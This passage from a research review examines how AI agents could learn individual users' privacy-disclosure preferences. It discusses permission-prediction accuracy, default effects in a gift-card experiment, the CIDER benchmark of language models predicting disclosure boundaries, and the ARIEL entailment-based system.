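Accuracy also varied between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth whom the hybrid predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. For one user it was 49%, no better than chance. This person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life, so examples from one group of topics led to wrong predictions about the other. The hybrid also tended to follow the collaborative filter's suggestions when they were wrong, which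 replaced the user's preference with something closer to a norm.

More history helped, but it reduced the two errors at different speeds:

| Questions in the user's history | Over-sharing | Over-withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that of always sharing, although always sharing would have over-shared in every case where the user refused. One to four questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. Most of that early gain came from fewer undue refusals, whereas over-sharing was still falling at the end of the table. A few examples seem to be enough for the model to learn that a user is generally willing to share, but it needs more to learn what that user would refuse to share. An agent that starts acting alone after a handful of prompts would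 still have a high rate of over-sharing, the more harmful error.

The main limitation of the 85% figure is that the test excluded decisions where participants asked the assistant to check with them again. When the assistant asked for data it needed, participants gave a permanent answer only about 45% of the time on average. Excluding the other decisions is reasonable for a system that automates only what users want automated, but nobody knows how well the predictor would do on them.

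Those answers may also be the most informative about the trade-off. When the assistant needed a cloud drive for a travel task, usually to fetch documents such as passport scans, participants chose "always share" 18% of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 56% of the time. Some who chose to be asked again may have been close to refusing. Others may have been happy to share but wanted to see each request, a preference about control that a yes-or-no predictor can't represent. It also can't choose how much detail to disclose, and it leaves no written rules for the user to check.

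All of these decisions were hypothetical. *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, by Tan, Sharif and colleagues, notes that earlier work found it difficult to learn from hypothetical studies how much people really value privacy. Wu and colleagues tried to make the answers more realistic by first asking participants about their privacy concerns, to put them in a careful frame of mind. This may have brought the answers closer to participants' considered preferences, but it could also have made them more cautious than usual.

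### From choices to a trade-off weight

These predictors produce an answer, not a trade-off weight. To get a weight, we need a model of how benefit and risk lead to a choice. With b for benefit and r for risk, sharing scores b − wr, as in the absence example, and withholding scores 0. With only two options, the probability formula from the study of models' economic preferences reduces to

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(b − wr)))

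where k measures consistency and equals 1 divided by the temperature. A person with a high k almost always picks the option with the better score, while a person with a k near 0 chooses almost at random.

A user is indifferent when the probability of sharing is 50%, so b − wr = 0 and w = b/r. Someone who is indifferent at b = 3 and r = 2 has a weight of 1.5. If k = 1, the same person shares 88% of the time when the benefit rises to 5 and 12% of the time when it falls to 1.

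Nobody has to find the exact point of indifference. The model can be rewritten as

log( P(share) / P(withhold) ) = kb − kwr

which is a logistic regression with benefit and risk as its two variables. If the fitted coefficient is 2 for benefit and −3 for risk, then k = 2 and w = 3/2 = 1.5. The choices must include different levels of both benefit and risk and, as the absence example showed, some close calls.

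The estimated weight will also be wrong if the user misjudges the risk. Suppose a user with a weight of 1.5 thinks a disclosure has a risk of 2 when the true risk is 4. The user is indifferent at a benefit of 3. A researcher who knows the true risk divides 3 by 4 and gets a weight of 0.75, so the user appears to care half as much about privacy as they actually do. An agent that uses 0.75 with the true risk will share when the benefit is 4, since 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1. The user would refuse if they knew the true risk, since 4 − 1.5 × 4 = −2. The chatbot users who didn't know that a model could memorise their input were in a similar position.

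One remedy is to ask users how risky they think a disclosure is and use their answers in the regression. This gives a better estimate of the weight, but someone still has to decide whether the agent should act on the user's beliefs about risk or on more accurate ones.

Wu and colleagues did not measure the benefit or risk of each request, so we can't estimate a weight from their data. Participants granted 89% of requests they correctly saw as needed and 38% of those they correctly saw as unneeded, so benefit probably mattered to them, but we can't tell how much benefit one unit of risk would cancel out.

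### Gift cards and the starting point

The model assumes that the weight a person gives to privacy stays the same when the offer changes. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) kept the offer the same and changed how they presented it.

Research assistants stood outside two women's clothing stores in a shopping mall near Pittsburgh and offered shoppers a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy for the real test, which came when the shopper collected her card. The choice was between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that would let the researchers link her name to her purchases. Choosing the $12 card therefore meant selling some information about future purchases for $2. The researchers randomly assigned 349 women to different versions of this choice.

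| How the shopper met the choice | Number choosing | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Received the $10 card, could swap it | 71 | 52.1% |
| Chose between both, $10 card described first | 83 | 42.2% |
| Chose between both, $12 card described first | 60 | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card, could swap it | 62 | 9.7% |

Swapping took almost no effort because both bins of cards were within reach. In a fifth version, the $12 card was the anonymous one, and 95.7% of shoppers chose it, so they evidently understood the task. The order in which the cards were described had a weaker effect than which card a shopper already held, and that weaker effect could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.056).

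Benefit and risk were the same in all four rows, so a researcher who applied the choice model to each row separately would get four different weights. The model needs another term, s, for the pull of the starting position:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(b − wr + s)))

Here s is positive if sharing is the starting position and negative if withholding is. If we assume the starting position pulls equally strongly in both directions, and treat the shoppers in the first and last rows as one average person, we get k(b − wr) = 1.07 and ks = 1.16. The pull of the card already in hand was therefore slightly stronger than the net attraction of the extra $2.

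Many of the shoppers still seem to have had firm preferences. About 10% chose anonymity even when they had to give up $2 they already held, and about 48% took the money even when they already had anonymity. Assuming nobody would swap whichever card they were given, the remaining 42% or so would keep the card they received first. An agent could learn about the preferences of someone in the first two groups from one choice, but a choice by someone in the third group would mostly reflect the design of the prompt.

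Matt Robb's "allow always" is hard to interpret for the same reason. If an app preselects sharing, many users will leave it on, and an agent that learns from their choices will infer that they give privacy little weight. It may then share automatically, making sharing the default for the next decision too. Acquisti and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give away more data, and so feel they have even less.

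The experiment is limited evidence about agents. Each woman made only one choice, so the experiment couldn't show the same person changing her mind. The stakes were $2 and a record of where she spent a gift card. We can't assume that a default would have as much influence on whether someone discloses a diagnosis, or that it would have none.

### What the privacy paradox says about choices

Acquisti and colleagues review an earlier experiment that illustrates the privacy paradox. People who had expressed strong concern about privacy revealed personal information in exchange for small discounts. Some commentators have concluded that people don't really care about privacy, because what people do is better evidence than what they say.

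*Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) describes this as one of two common explanations. The other is that people don't know what they are giving up. The gift cards are evidence against the first, because if actions simply revealed preferences, the card a woman happened to receive should have made no difference. Svirsky also reports an online experiment that neither explanation fully accounts for. People who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave their data away for a small bonus when they could avoid seeing the consequences, according to a later version of the paper, *Privacy and Information Avoidance*. They did not behave this way when choosing between two sums of money.

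Those people could have found out but didn't, so they were not simply ignorant. In the choice model, they seem to give their risk no weight when they can avoid seeing it. An agent whose prompts hid the consequences behind a link would therefore learn a much lower weight than one whose prompts stated them.

The permission study contains a milder version of the paradox, in which participants' stated concerns helped predict their decisions about travel requests but were almost no help for finance requests. Participants who named travel as a concern chose "always share" for 20% of travel requests, compared with 36% for all participants. But those who named finance chose it for 22% of finance requests, the same as everyone else, and chose "never share" slightly less often (14% against 17%).

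### Privacy concern or dislike of a gamble

Even when people know the risk and have real money at stake, they may refuse to share data for reasons unrelated to privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the human-computer interaction conference CHI, tested this with 610 people recruited online. Participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit three personal characteristics to an AI system. These could leak to a pricing algorithm, which would charge the participant 30 coins more for a later purchase.

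If p is the leak probability that a person expects and c is the non-monetary cost of a possible leak to them, a person who only cares about averages shares when

35 − 30p − c > 20, or 30p + c < 15

If p is 30%, the person shares as long as c is below 6. If p is 45%, the person shares as long as c is below 1.5. A refusal could therefore come from someone who cares a lot about privacy or from someone who cares a little but expects a leak. This is the same problem as misjudged risk, with p in place of r.

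The researchers addressed this by adding a neutral version of the choice, in which participants still submitted their data but the extra charge came from a lottery instead of a leak. Any difference between the versions should then reflect how people feel about leaks.

When participants knew that the probability was 30%, about half chose the personalised basket in every version, although accepting it was the better bet on average. Someone who saw only a leak version might have thought the other half were protecting their privacy, but about as many people refused the neutral lottery. When participants knew only that the probability was between 10% and 50%, 56% accepted in the neutral version, 42% when their answers about risk, patience and generosity could leak, and 34% when their gender, age and income range could. Both leak results were significantly below the neutral one, but not significantly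 different from each other.

Agents seldom know the exact probability that a disclosure will cause harm, so the vaguer version is probably closer to real use. Erlei and colleagues suggest that vagueness made people more pessimistic about leaks, so they expected less profit from sharing and had less reason to accept the risk of a leak they would dislike. If so, a clearer prompt could change what a user shares without changing how much they care about privacy.

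The experiment nearly measures disclosure under a trade-off between benefit and risk, but it does not estimate a weight for each person. The leak was also artificial, since the data went only to a pricing algorithm inside the experiment. An agent that tells a colleague about the user's illness creates a social risk that a fixed charge doesn't capture.

Participants could also bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. Those who had chosen personalisation bid more on average than those who had refused it, 17.7 coins against 13.6. In theory they should have bid less, because accepting the risk suggests that it bothered them less. The averages include the lottery version, so they don't measure concern about privacy alone. Still, an agent would have been wrong to infer from the first group's willingness to share that they would not pay for protection.

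An agent that learns from permission decisions should therefore record, along with each answer, which option was preselected, what the prompt said about the risk and what the user believed the data was for. It could also occasionally repeat a request with the other option preselected, and treat the answer as evidence of a preference only if it stays the same. That takes more prompts, but it would help distinguish users like the 10% who paid to keep their anonymity from those who kept whichever card they had.

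## Predicting which disclosures a person would accept

Permission prompts ask whether an agent may use a piece of data. An agent that writes messages must also decide how to word the disclosure. For example, it can name someone or write "a friend", and it can mention an illness or describe the whole course of treatment. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo and colleagues) asked people which of several such versions they would accept. A year later, *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the answers to test how well language models can predict them. The best models got about 72% of the answers right, while a simple rule that ignores both the person and the situation would have got about 62%. It is unknown how close 72% is to the best possible result, because the researchers never asked anyone the same question twice.

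### Nine versions of one message

Guo and colleagues had earlier tried to help people write their own privacy rules, but found this difficult, mainly because people were often unaware of the risks. This time they gave people finished messages to accept or refuse.

They chose 61 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a benchmark of more than 500 situations in which someone shares information against a privacy norm. People share their own information in 20 of these scenarios and someone else's in the other 41. In one, a friend of Emily, who has survived violence by a partner, is messaging a mutual friend about Emily's new daily routine.

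OpenAI's o3 model wrote nine versions of each message by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, the sender refers to Emily as "a friend of mine", as "our close friend" or by name. The least detailed version mentions only a healthier routine. The next mentions morning jogs, a support meeting and a first therapy session, and the most detailed adds that she jogs at the park and that the meeting was at Haven of Hope. One of the researchers rated the versions from 15 scenarios without seeing the intended levels, and the ratings matched those levels almost perfectly.

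The team recruited 169 US adults through Prolific in August 2025. Each participant read about ten scenarios and answered yes or no to whether they would feel comfortable with each version. The researchers randomly assigned each person one role for the whole study, which produced 63 senders, 42 subjects and 64 recipients. They told 85 participants that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically, while the other 84 judged messages that the sender would send personally.

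A person's nine answers form their disclosure boundary for that situation. Guo and colleagues write it as

y = f(p, c), with y ∈ {0, 1}⁹

where p is the person's hidden privacy preference and c is the context, meaning the scenario, the role and whether an AI sends the message. Each of the nine entries in y is 1 if the person accepts that version and 0 if they refuse it.

### Where people drew the line

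The participant who accepted only general messages about a traumatic experience is P134 in the study. Only one scenario in the published list fits this case, and in it the message goes to a friend who is competing with the subject for a job. P113 also played the subject in that scenario, with an AI agent sending the message. One model predicted that P113 would accept all nine versions and was wrong every time, so P113 must have refused them all. The same norm applied to both people, so an agent could not have used it to predict that P134 would accept a general message and P113 would accept nothing.

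Of the 1,681 boundaries in the first study, 72% allowed some of the nine versions and ruled out others, 15% allowed all nine, and 13% allowed none. A single yes or no about the topic would have misrepresented most of them. Guo and colleagues also report that all 169 participants drew different boundaries in at least two of their scenarios.

The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted each version.

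| | No identifiers | Indirect identifiers | Name or other direct identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Adding a name to the vaguest message lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points, while adding full detail lowered it by only 18. Extra detail mattered less once a message named the person, perhaps because few people would accept such a message anyway.

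In a regression on these answers, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 0.76 (e^−0.27), and each step up in identifiability multiplied them by about 0.50 (e^−0.69). One step up in identifiability therefore deterred people about as much as two and a half steps up in detail.

This shows how people weigh one kind of privacy risk against another, not how they weigh privacy against utility, because nobody asked participants how well each message would serve its purpose. A person may feel comfortable with a message that is too vague to be worth sending.

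The instructions probably strengthened both effects. Guo and colleagues told participants to judge the messages by their detail and identifiers, highlighted both in the text, and checked that people had understood. Even so, about a fifth of the boundaries broke the expected order on each dimension. For instance, someone might accept a detailed message but refuse a vaguer one with the same identifiers. Some of these answers could be mistakes, but a person may also have good reason to prefer the detailed message if the vague one sounds like gossip.

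### What changes when an AI sends the message

Telling participants that an AI assistant would send the message did not significantly change how many versions they accepted overall, but it did make them more wary of identifiers. For information about someone else, acceptance fell as the message became more identifiable, and it fell more than a third more steeply when the sender was an AI than when it was not.

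The contrast was sharper for people's own information. Including identifiers clearly lowered acceptance when an AI sent the message, but made no significant difference when people sent it themselves. If this holds outside the study, a user's old emails are an unreliable guide to what an agent should disclose, because someone who freely attaches their name to a story they tell may not want an assistant to do the same.

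It is hard to post anonymously from your own Facebook account, so the anonymous versions of messages about the sender presented the sender's experience as other people's. A Wikipedia editor, for example, would write about what "some Wikipedia editors" had been doing. People may have found this evasive when they imagined writing it themselves, which would hide any preference for anonymity. Participants' general attitudes to AI did not explain how they reacted to delegation.

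People also agreed less about what was acceptable when an AI was sending the information. Agreement was measured with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It fell from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients. Among subjects it fell from 0.37 to 0.32, which could easily be due to chance. Norms were therefore a weaker guide to what senders and recipients wanted when an AI did the sending.

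A questionnaire about privacy would probably do little to help an agent set its general level of caution for a user. The study included a 12-question scale of people's need for privacy. Those who scored higher reacted more strongly to identifiers, but they did not accept significantly fewer messages overall. Older participants did not either.

### Twelve models and six past scenarios

For the prediction test, Guo and colleagues removed a faulty scenario and some other answers, leaving 1,650 boundaries from the same 169 people. They gave 12 language models up to six of a person's past scenarios and asked them to predict the boundaries in that person's remaining two to four scenarios, 636 in total. The researchers used only in-context learning and did not turn the answers into explicit rules.

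The models always saw the full text of the new scenario and its nine messages. The history came in three forms:

- **Full text:** the past scenarios, all the messages and the person's answers.
- **Labels:** the answers with each message's level of detail and identifiability, but none of the text.
- **Answers only:** nine yes-or-no answers for each scenario in shuffled order, without text or labels. All a model could learn from these was how many of the nine versions the person had accepted each time.

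The table shows the percentage of answers that seven of the models predicted correctly. Every participant counts equally in these averages.

| Model | No history | 1 scenario, full text | 6 scenarios, answers only | 6 scenarios, labels | 6 scenarios, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87 | 65.37 | 65.86 | 68.69 | 72.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57 | 65.65 | 66.64 | 69.41 | 71.98 |
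| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70 | 64.33 | 61.77 | 66.18 | 68.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.85 | 65.81 | 63.02 | 67.04 | 68.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.57 | 63.15 | 56.61 | 62.97 | 63.41 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 51.23 | 57.40 | 52.06 | 62.69 | 61.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.34 | 56.35 | 51.88 | 58.50 | 57.77 |

When given the full text of six of a person's past scenarios, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted whether the person would accept about 6.5 of the nine versions, compared with about 5.5 without any history. Sonnet's accuracy rose by 11.41 percentage points, the largest gain from full-text history. Ministral gained slightly more from labels (11.46 points), but its accuracy without history was close to chance.

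GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 4.0 points when the history showed only how many versions a person usually accepted. Including which kinds of version they accepted added 2.8 points, and including the actual scenarios added another 3.8. Several smaller models gained little or nothing from the scenarios. They seem to have learned a general preference for vague and anonymous messages without connecting it to the situation.

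People accepted almost exactly half of all versions, so always predicting yes or always predicting no would be right about half the time. Guo and colleagues report these baselines and random guessing, but the acceptance rates can be used to build a stronger one. A fixed rule that refuses every version with a direct identifier, refuses the very detailed version with indirect identifiers, and accepts the other five would have been right about 62.4% of the time. It makes the same nine predictions for everyone in every scenario. The rule is based on rates that include the answers it predicts, but with only nine choices, this can't raise its accuracy much.

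Without history, no model reached 62.4%, and four of the 12 stayed below it even when given six full scenarios. GPT-5.4 made about a quarter fewer errors than the fixed rule. The best predictor of permission decisions made roughly half as many errors as always sharing would, but its task was probably easier because it excluded the cases where users wanted to be asked again.

GPT-5.4's accuracy improved less per scenario as the history grew. The first scenario added 3.5 points, the next three added 5.7 in total, and the last two added 1.4. Qwen3.5-9B became slightly less accurate when the history grew from four scenarios to six. Making the prompt terser or wordier changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

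The gap between large and small models matters because a record of what someone would reveal about their friends and health is sensitive. A small model can run on the user's own device, but the strongest models usually require sending that record to a company. Having a model reason at length does not easily close the gap. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points with full text and by 3 points with labels. Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, came within half a point of GPT-5.4.

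### Which errors the history removed

Most models did not improve on both kinds of error when given six past scenarios. In the next table, over-sharing is again a percentage of refusals, and over-withholding is a percentage of acceptances. Each cell gives the rate without history, then the rate with six full scenarios.

| Version | Model | Over-sharing | Over-withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, no identifiers | GPT-5.4 | 80% → 57% | 15% → 13% |
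| General, no identifiers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% → 66% | 27% → 10% |
| General, no identifiers | Qwen3.5-9B | 48% → 74% | 47% → 17% |
| Very detailed, direct identifier | GPT-5.4 | 2% → 10% | 91% → 55% |
| Very detailed, direct identifier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% → 7% | 70% → 59% |
| Very detailed, direct identifier | Qwen3.5-9B | 27% → 3% | 56% → 80% |

Without history, GPT-5.4 almost always predicted that people would refuse the fullest version, so it missed 91% of those who accepted it. With history, it correctly identified many of these people, but it also began to predict acceptance for some who refused. Qwen3.5-9B became more like the fixed rule when given history, predicting yes more often for vague messages and no more often for full ones. Its accuracy rose by almost seven points, but it became worse at identifying people whose answers were unusual.

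Sonnet was the only model that reduced both errors on all nine versions. It still predicted acceptance in two-thirds of the cases where someone refused even the vaguest message. An agent that relied on it would often send a message when the user wanted nothing sent, though the message would reveal little.

Accuracy over nine versions also doesn't measure what an agent has to do, which is choose one message to send or send none. An agent that always sent the vaguest anonymous version would stay within people's boundaries 74% of the time but would often be useless. A better test would have the agent choose a message, then check whether the person accepts it and whether it achieves its purpose.

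With six scenarios, a model got all nine versions wrong in 433 cases. The model only over-withheld in 261 of these, only over-shared in 64, and did both in 108. People accepted all nine versions about as often as they refused all nine, so the models had similar opportunities to make either one-sided mistake, but they over-withheld about four times as often. Wholly wrong predictions were rare, at about 2% of the total if the count covers all 12 models, or about 5% if it covers only the five whose explanations the researchers examined.

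Some of those explanations show a model applying a plausible generalisation to someone it doesn't fit. P2 played a bank branch manager telling coworkers about their own investments and savings. GPT-5.4 predicted that P2 would accept every version because the information was the manager's own, but P2 refused them all. Qwen3.5-9B predicted that P144 would accept every version of another person's investment strategies because they came from a close friend. P144 refused all nine, and the scenario list describes the two as casual acquaintances, so the model seems to have misread the relationship too. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its prediction, but a user who sees errors like these can easily correct them.

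### Individual predictions against norms and groups

To check whether predicting the individual was worthwhile, Guo and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's 636 predictions with two substitutes. One was the norm, for which they assumed that every version was unacceptable because all the scenarios violate privacy norms. The other was the average answer of the other people who had rated the same context. They measured how far each lay from the person's real answers:

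distance = (1/9) × Σ |real answer − predicted answer|

GPT-5.4 was at least as close as the norm in 83.02% of cases, as the group in 71.70%, and as both in 63.68%.

The norm was a weak baseline. Predicting that a person will refuse every disclosure is wrong about half the time, and the norm probably does not require refusing them all. "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine" reveals neither Emily's name nor the violence, so someone who accepts it may not be departing from any norm.

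The group's prediction was a stronger baseline, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage because it was a fraction, while GPT-5.4 answered yes or no. If three of four other people accept a version, the group's prediction is 0.75. If the user also has a 75% chance of accepting, the expected distance between the prediction and the user's choice is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Rounding the prediction up to yes would reduce this to 0.25. A comparison with rounded predictions would be fairer and might well narrow GPT-5.4's lead.

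The answers themselves are better evidence for individual prediction, because knowing the person helped more than knowing the situation. Two people's boundaries in the same context agreed on 59% of versions on average, while one person's boundaries in two different contexts agreed on 64%. The acceptance rates imply that any two boundaries would agree on about 54% if answers depended only on the version. Some of the agreement within a person may reflect a habit of saying yes or no in surveys, or the fact that each person kept the same role throughout.

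### When the information is about someone else

GPT-5.4 also mispredicted all nine versions of a scenario in which an athletic coach tells a close friend about an athlete's recurring knee injury. P163, who played the coach, accepted every version. GPT-5.4 had predicted refusals on the grounds that a coach has a professional duty of confidentiality and the friend had no part in the athlete's care. Measured by fidelity to the user, all nine predictions are errors of over-withholding, although the athlete might have preferred that the coach not share the information.

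An agent can match its user's choices perfectly and still reveal private information about someone who never agreed to use the agent. Communication privacy management theory holds that people can own private information jointly. A friend who hears a secret becomes a co-owner and shares responsibility for who else learns it, but the person it concerns remains an owner too. On this view, that person's limits on sharing matter as well as the user's.

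In the study by Guo and colleagues, subjects did not accept significantly fewer messages than senders, and they were no more sensitive to detail or identifiers. Guo and colleagues had described subjects as the most conservative party, based on earlier research. Recipients were less bothered by identifiers than the other two groups when the information concerned a third party.

Similar averages for senders and subjects don't show that a particular sender and subject agree, so they don't justify using the sender's preference in place of the subject's. If each accepts half of the versions, they may accept the same half or have no version in common. About 51% of participants accepted the middle version, which had moderate detail and indirect identifiers. Two people who decided independently at that rate would both accept it about 26% of the time.

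The study did not pair real senders with the people they were writing about. The subjects were also imagining someone else's trauma or illness, and people who had lived through it might be more cautious. The chatbot user who uploaded other people's full names but disliked the thought of someone uploading hers shows how differently a person can judge sharing others' information and having their own shared.

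One possible rule lets users be stricter than the norm about other people's information but not more permissive. An agent working for the coach would then not mention the knee even if the coach didn't mind sharing. This rule can be too strict, since P134 was willing to have a friend's agent share a general message that the norm would probably have blocked. Some disclosures also help the person they concern. In another scenario, a colleague tells the whole office that a coworker has coeliac disease, which could prevent an illness if someone is about to order lunch. Asking the coworker first would solve the problem. If there is no time to ask, a message that mentions a gluten-free guest without naming them would provide most of the benefit.

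### How accurate a predictor could be

The scenarios were hypothetical, and all of them involved sharing that violates a norm. The study didn't include ordinary disclosures, such as giving a clinic a name to book an appointment. Models might predict those better, because most of them did better in contexts where participants agreed with each other, but the study didn't test this. The researchers also told participants to expect about 12 minutes for some 90 judgments and a set of questionnaires, which leaves less than eight seconds per message. The answers are therefore fast reactions, closer to stated preferences than to considered ones.

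Fast answers are likely to contain slips, and slips limit how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a person has a settled preference about each version but gives the opposite answer with probability 1 − q. A predictor that knew every preference would be right with probability q. If the person answered the same question twice, and the slips were independent, the two answers would match with probability

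a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives the best possible accuracy:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

| Same answer when asked again (a) | Best possible accuracy (q) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 70% | 81.6% |
| 60% | 72.4% |

These figures assume that slips are equally likely on every version. Slips are probably more common near the boundary, where people hesitate, which would lower the best possible accuracy. In the extreme case, where people always answer some questions the same way and toss a coin on the rest, the best possible accuracy falls to *a*.

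All the answers come from a single session in which nobody saw a scenario twice, so the rate at which people repeat their own answers, a, is unknown. People presumably agree with themselves at least as often on one scenario as across two different ones, so a should be at least 64%. At exactly 64%, the formula gives a best possible accuracy of 76%, and GPT-5.4's 72.45% would be close to that limit. If people repeat 90% of their answers, GPT-5.4 could still improve by more than 20 points.

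Repeating two of the ten scenarios at the end of the survey would have given a first estimate of how often people's answers change, although some people would have remembered their earlier answers. Repeating them a few weeks later would avoid most of that problem, but some preferences will have changed by then, and the answers alone wouldn't distinguish a new preference from a slip. An agent should ignore slips but has to learn new preferences. Asking people why they changed their answers would help to separate the two.

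## Inferring new privacy decisions from past ones

When a language model predicts someone's disclosure choices from examples, the user can't reliably tell which example determined the prediction. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIEL (Agentic Reasoning with Individualized Entailment Logic), a system that decides alone only when past decisions imply an answer, and otherwise asks the user. ARIEL made fewer mistakes than a model prompted with the same past decisions, but largely because it passed between a quarter and a half of the requests back to the user. It also assumes that someone who shares sensitive data will share less sensitive data in the same circumstances, which is not always true.

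### From profiles to precedents

Software that makes privacy decisions for people is older than language models. In the mid-2010s, researchers grouped phone users with similar preferences into profiles, and an assistant used a person's profile to help set their app permissions. Later assistants predicted individual decisions with logistic regression or collaborative filtering, and others followed fixed rules. Flemings and colleagues object that the learned predictors need many users to upload their decisions to one place, and that rules for one domain are hard to transfer to another.

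*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) still uses profiles. It proposes an agent that answers websites' consent requests, starting from the user's own assessment of their motivation and privacy knowledge. For an "unconcerned" user it might accept analytics cookies on news sites, while for a "fundamentalist" it would reject third-party tracking. Nobody has tested the proposal. A profile would give an agent a basis for decisions about a new user, whereas ARIEL needs past decisions. But a profile would hide the differences between tasks that came up in the chatbot interviews.

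### How ARIEL decides

ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity:

R = {d, u, s, r, t}

Here d is the data, u the subject, s the sender, r the recipient, and t the transmission principle, which covers the purpose and any conditions. ARIEL's memory holds past requests, each with the user's judgment that sharing was appropriate or inappropriate. It then works in five steps:

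1. **Rank the values.** Before any new request arrives, a language model reads the user's past decisions and sorts data types into levels by sensitivity, senders by authority, recipients by trust and authority, and transmission principles by relevance and safeguards. Level 1 is always the safest. If the user approved a disclosure to parents and refused the same one to friends, parents rank as more trusted. Where the history gives no guidance, the model relies on general norms.
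2. **Find similar requests.** ARIEL selects past requests that differ from the new one in at most one parameter.
3. **Map the difference.** The model assigns the old and new values of that parameter to levels.
4. **Apply the rule.** A past approval carries over if the new value is at the same level or a lower one. A past refusal carries over if the new value is at the same level or a higher one.
5. **Count the results.** The majority decides. If there is a tie, or nothing carries over, ARIEL asks the user.

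In the researchers' main example, a user has approved giving a bank their full Social Security number to open a checking account. The same bank then asks for part of the number for the same purpose. Only the data type differs, and part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so the approval carries over. The inference doesn't work in reverse, because someone who gave the bank four digits has not shown that they would give it all nine.

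| Past decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full number | Part of the number | Approve |
| Approved part of the number | Full number | Ask the user |
| Refused part of the number | Full number | Refuse |
| Refused full number | Part of the number | Ask the user |

For a given recipient and purpose, the user's disclosure boundary therefore lies between the highest level they have approved and the lowest they have refused. ARIEL prompts the user about the levels in between, and each answer narrows that range.

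Past decisions can also conflict. Suppose the user agreed to give the bank their full number but refused to give it their phone number, which ranks lower. When the bank asks for part of the number, the approval counts as one vote for sharing and the refusal as one against, so ARIEL asks the user. If the user had also refused to give part of the number to a more trusted bank for the same purpose, ARIEL would refuse by two votes to one. Voting treats the conflict as noise, but the conflict may mean that the ranking doesn't fit the user. Flemings and colleagues mention a version that would ask the user whenever precedents conflict.

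### What the 40.6% measures

ARIEL's test used answers from two older surveys. Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, asked 1,738 people how acceptable it would be for a voice assistant such as Alexa to pass their data to various people, companies and agencies. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, asked about student data, for example whether a professor could tell parents about poor grades. Both groups were looking for norms that most people share, whereas ARIEL's developers used the answers to study individuals.

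Flemings and colleagues used data from 500 participants in the smart-home survey and 302 in the education survey. For each participant, they treated 60 answers as past decisions and ten as new requests. Participants had refused 65% of the new smart-home requests and 54% of the education ones. The researchers dropped neutral answers from the smart-home data, so this test, like the one on permission decisions, leaves out cases where people were undecided.

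They report F1 scores, which combine two measures. For approvals, precision (P) is the share of the system's approvals that the user also approved, and recall (R) is the share of the user's approvals that the system also approved:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A low F1 on approvals could come from over-sharing, which lowers precision, or over-withholding, which lowers recall. A low F1 on refusals could also come from either error. The table gives the results for GPT-5, with F1 in percent.

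| Method | Smart home: approvals | Smart home: refusals | Requests decided | Education: approvals | Education: refusals | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge of norms | 27.1 | 78.3 | 100% | 62.9 | 55.6 | 100% |
| Norms listed in the prompt | 58.4 | 71.1 | 100% | 51.2 | 69.2 | 100% |
| Past decisions in the prompt | 79.0 | 90.6 | 100% | 74.0 | 82.9 | 100% |
| Past decisions, may abstain | 80.0 | 91.1 | 98% | 74.4 | 83.2 | 98% |
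| ARIEL | 87.4 | 94.2 | 76% | 84.8 | 89.2 | 53% |

The 40.6% in the paper's abstract comes from the education approvals. ARIEL raised F1 from 74.4 to 84.8, which cut the gap to a perfect score from 25.6 points to 15.2. On refusals, the gap fell by 36%, from 16.8 points to 10.8.

But the model that could abstain decided 2,961 of the 3,020 education requests, while ARIEL decided only 1,603. A fairer comparison uses only the requests that ARIEL decided. The researchers report how plain prompting with past decisions did on those requests:

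| Survey and model | Approvals: prompting | Approvals: ARIEL | Refusals: prompting | Refusals: ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
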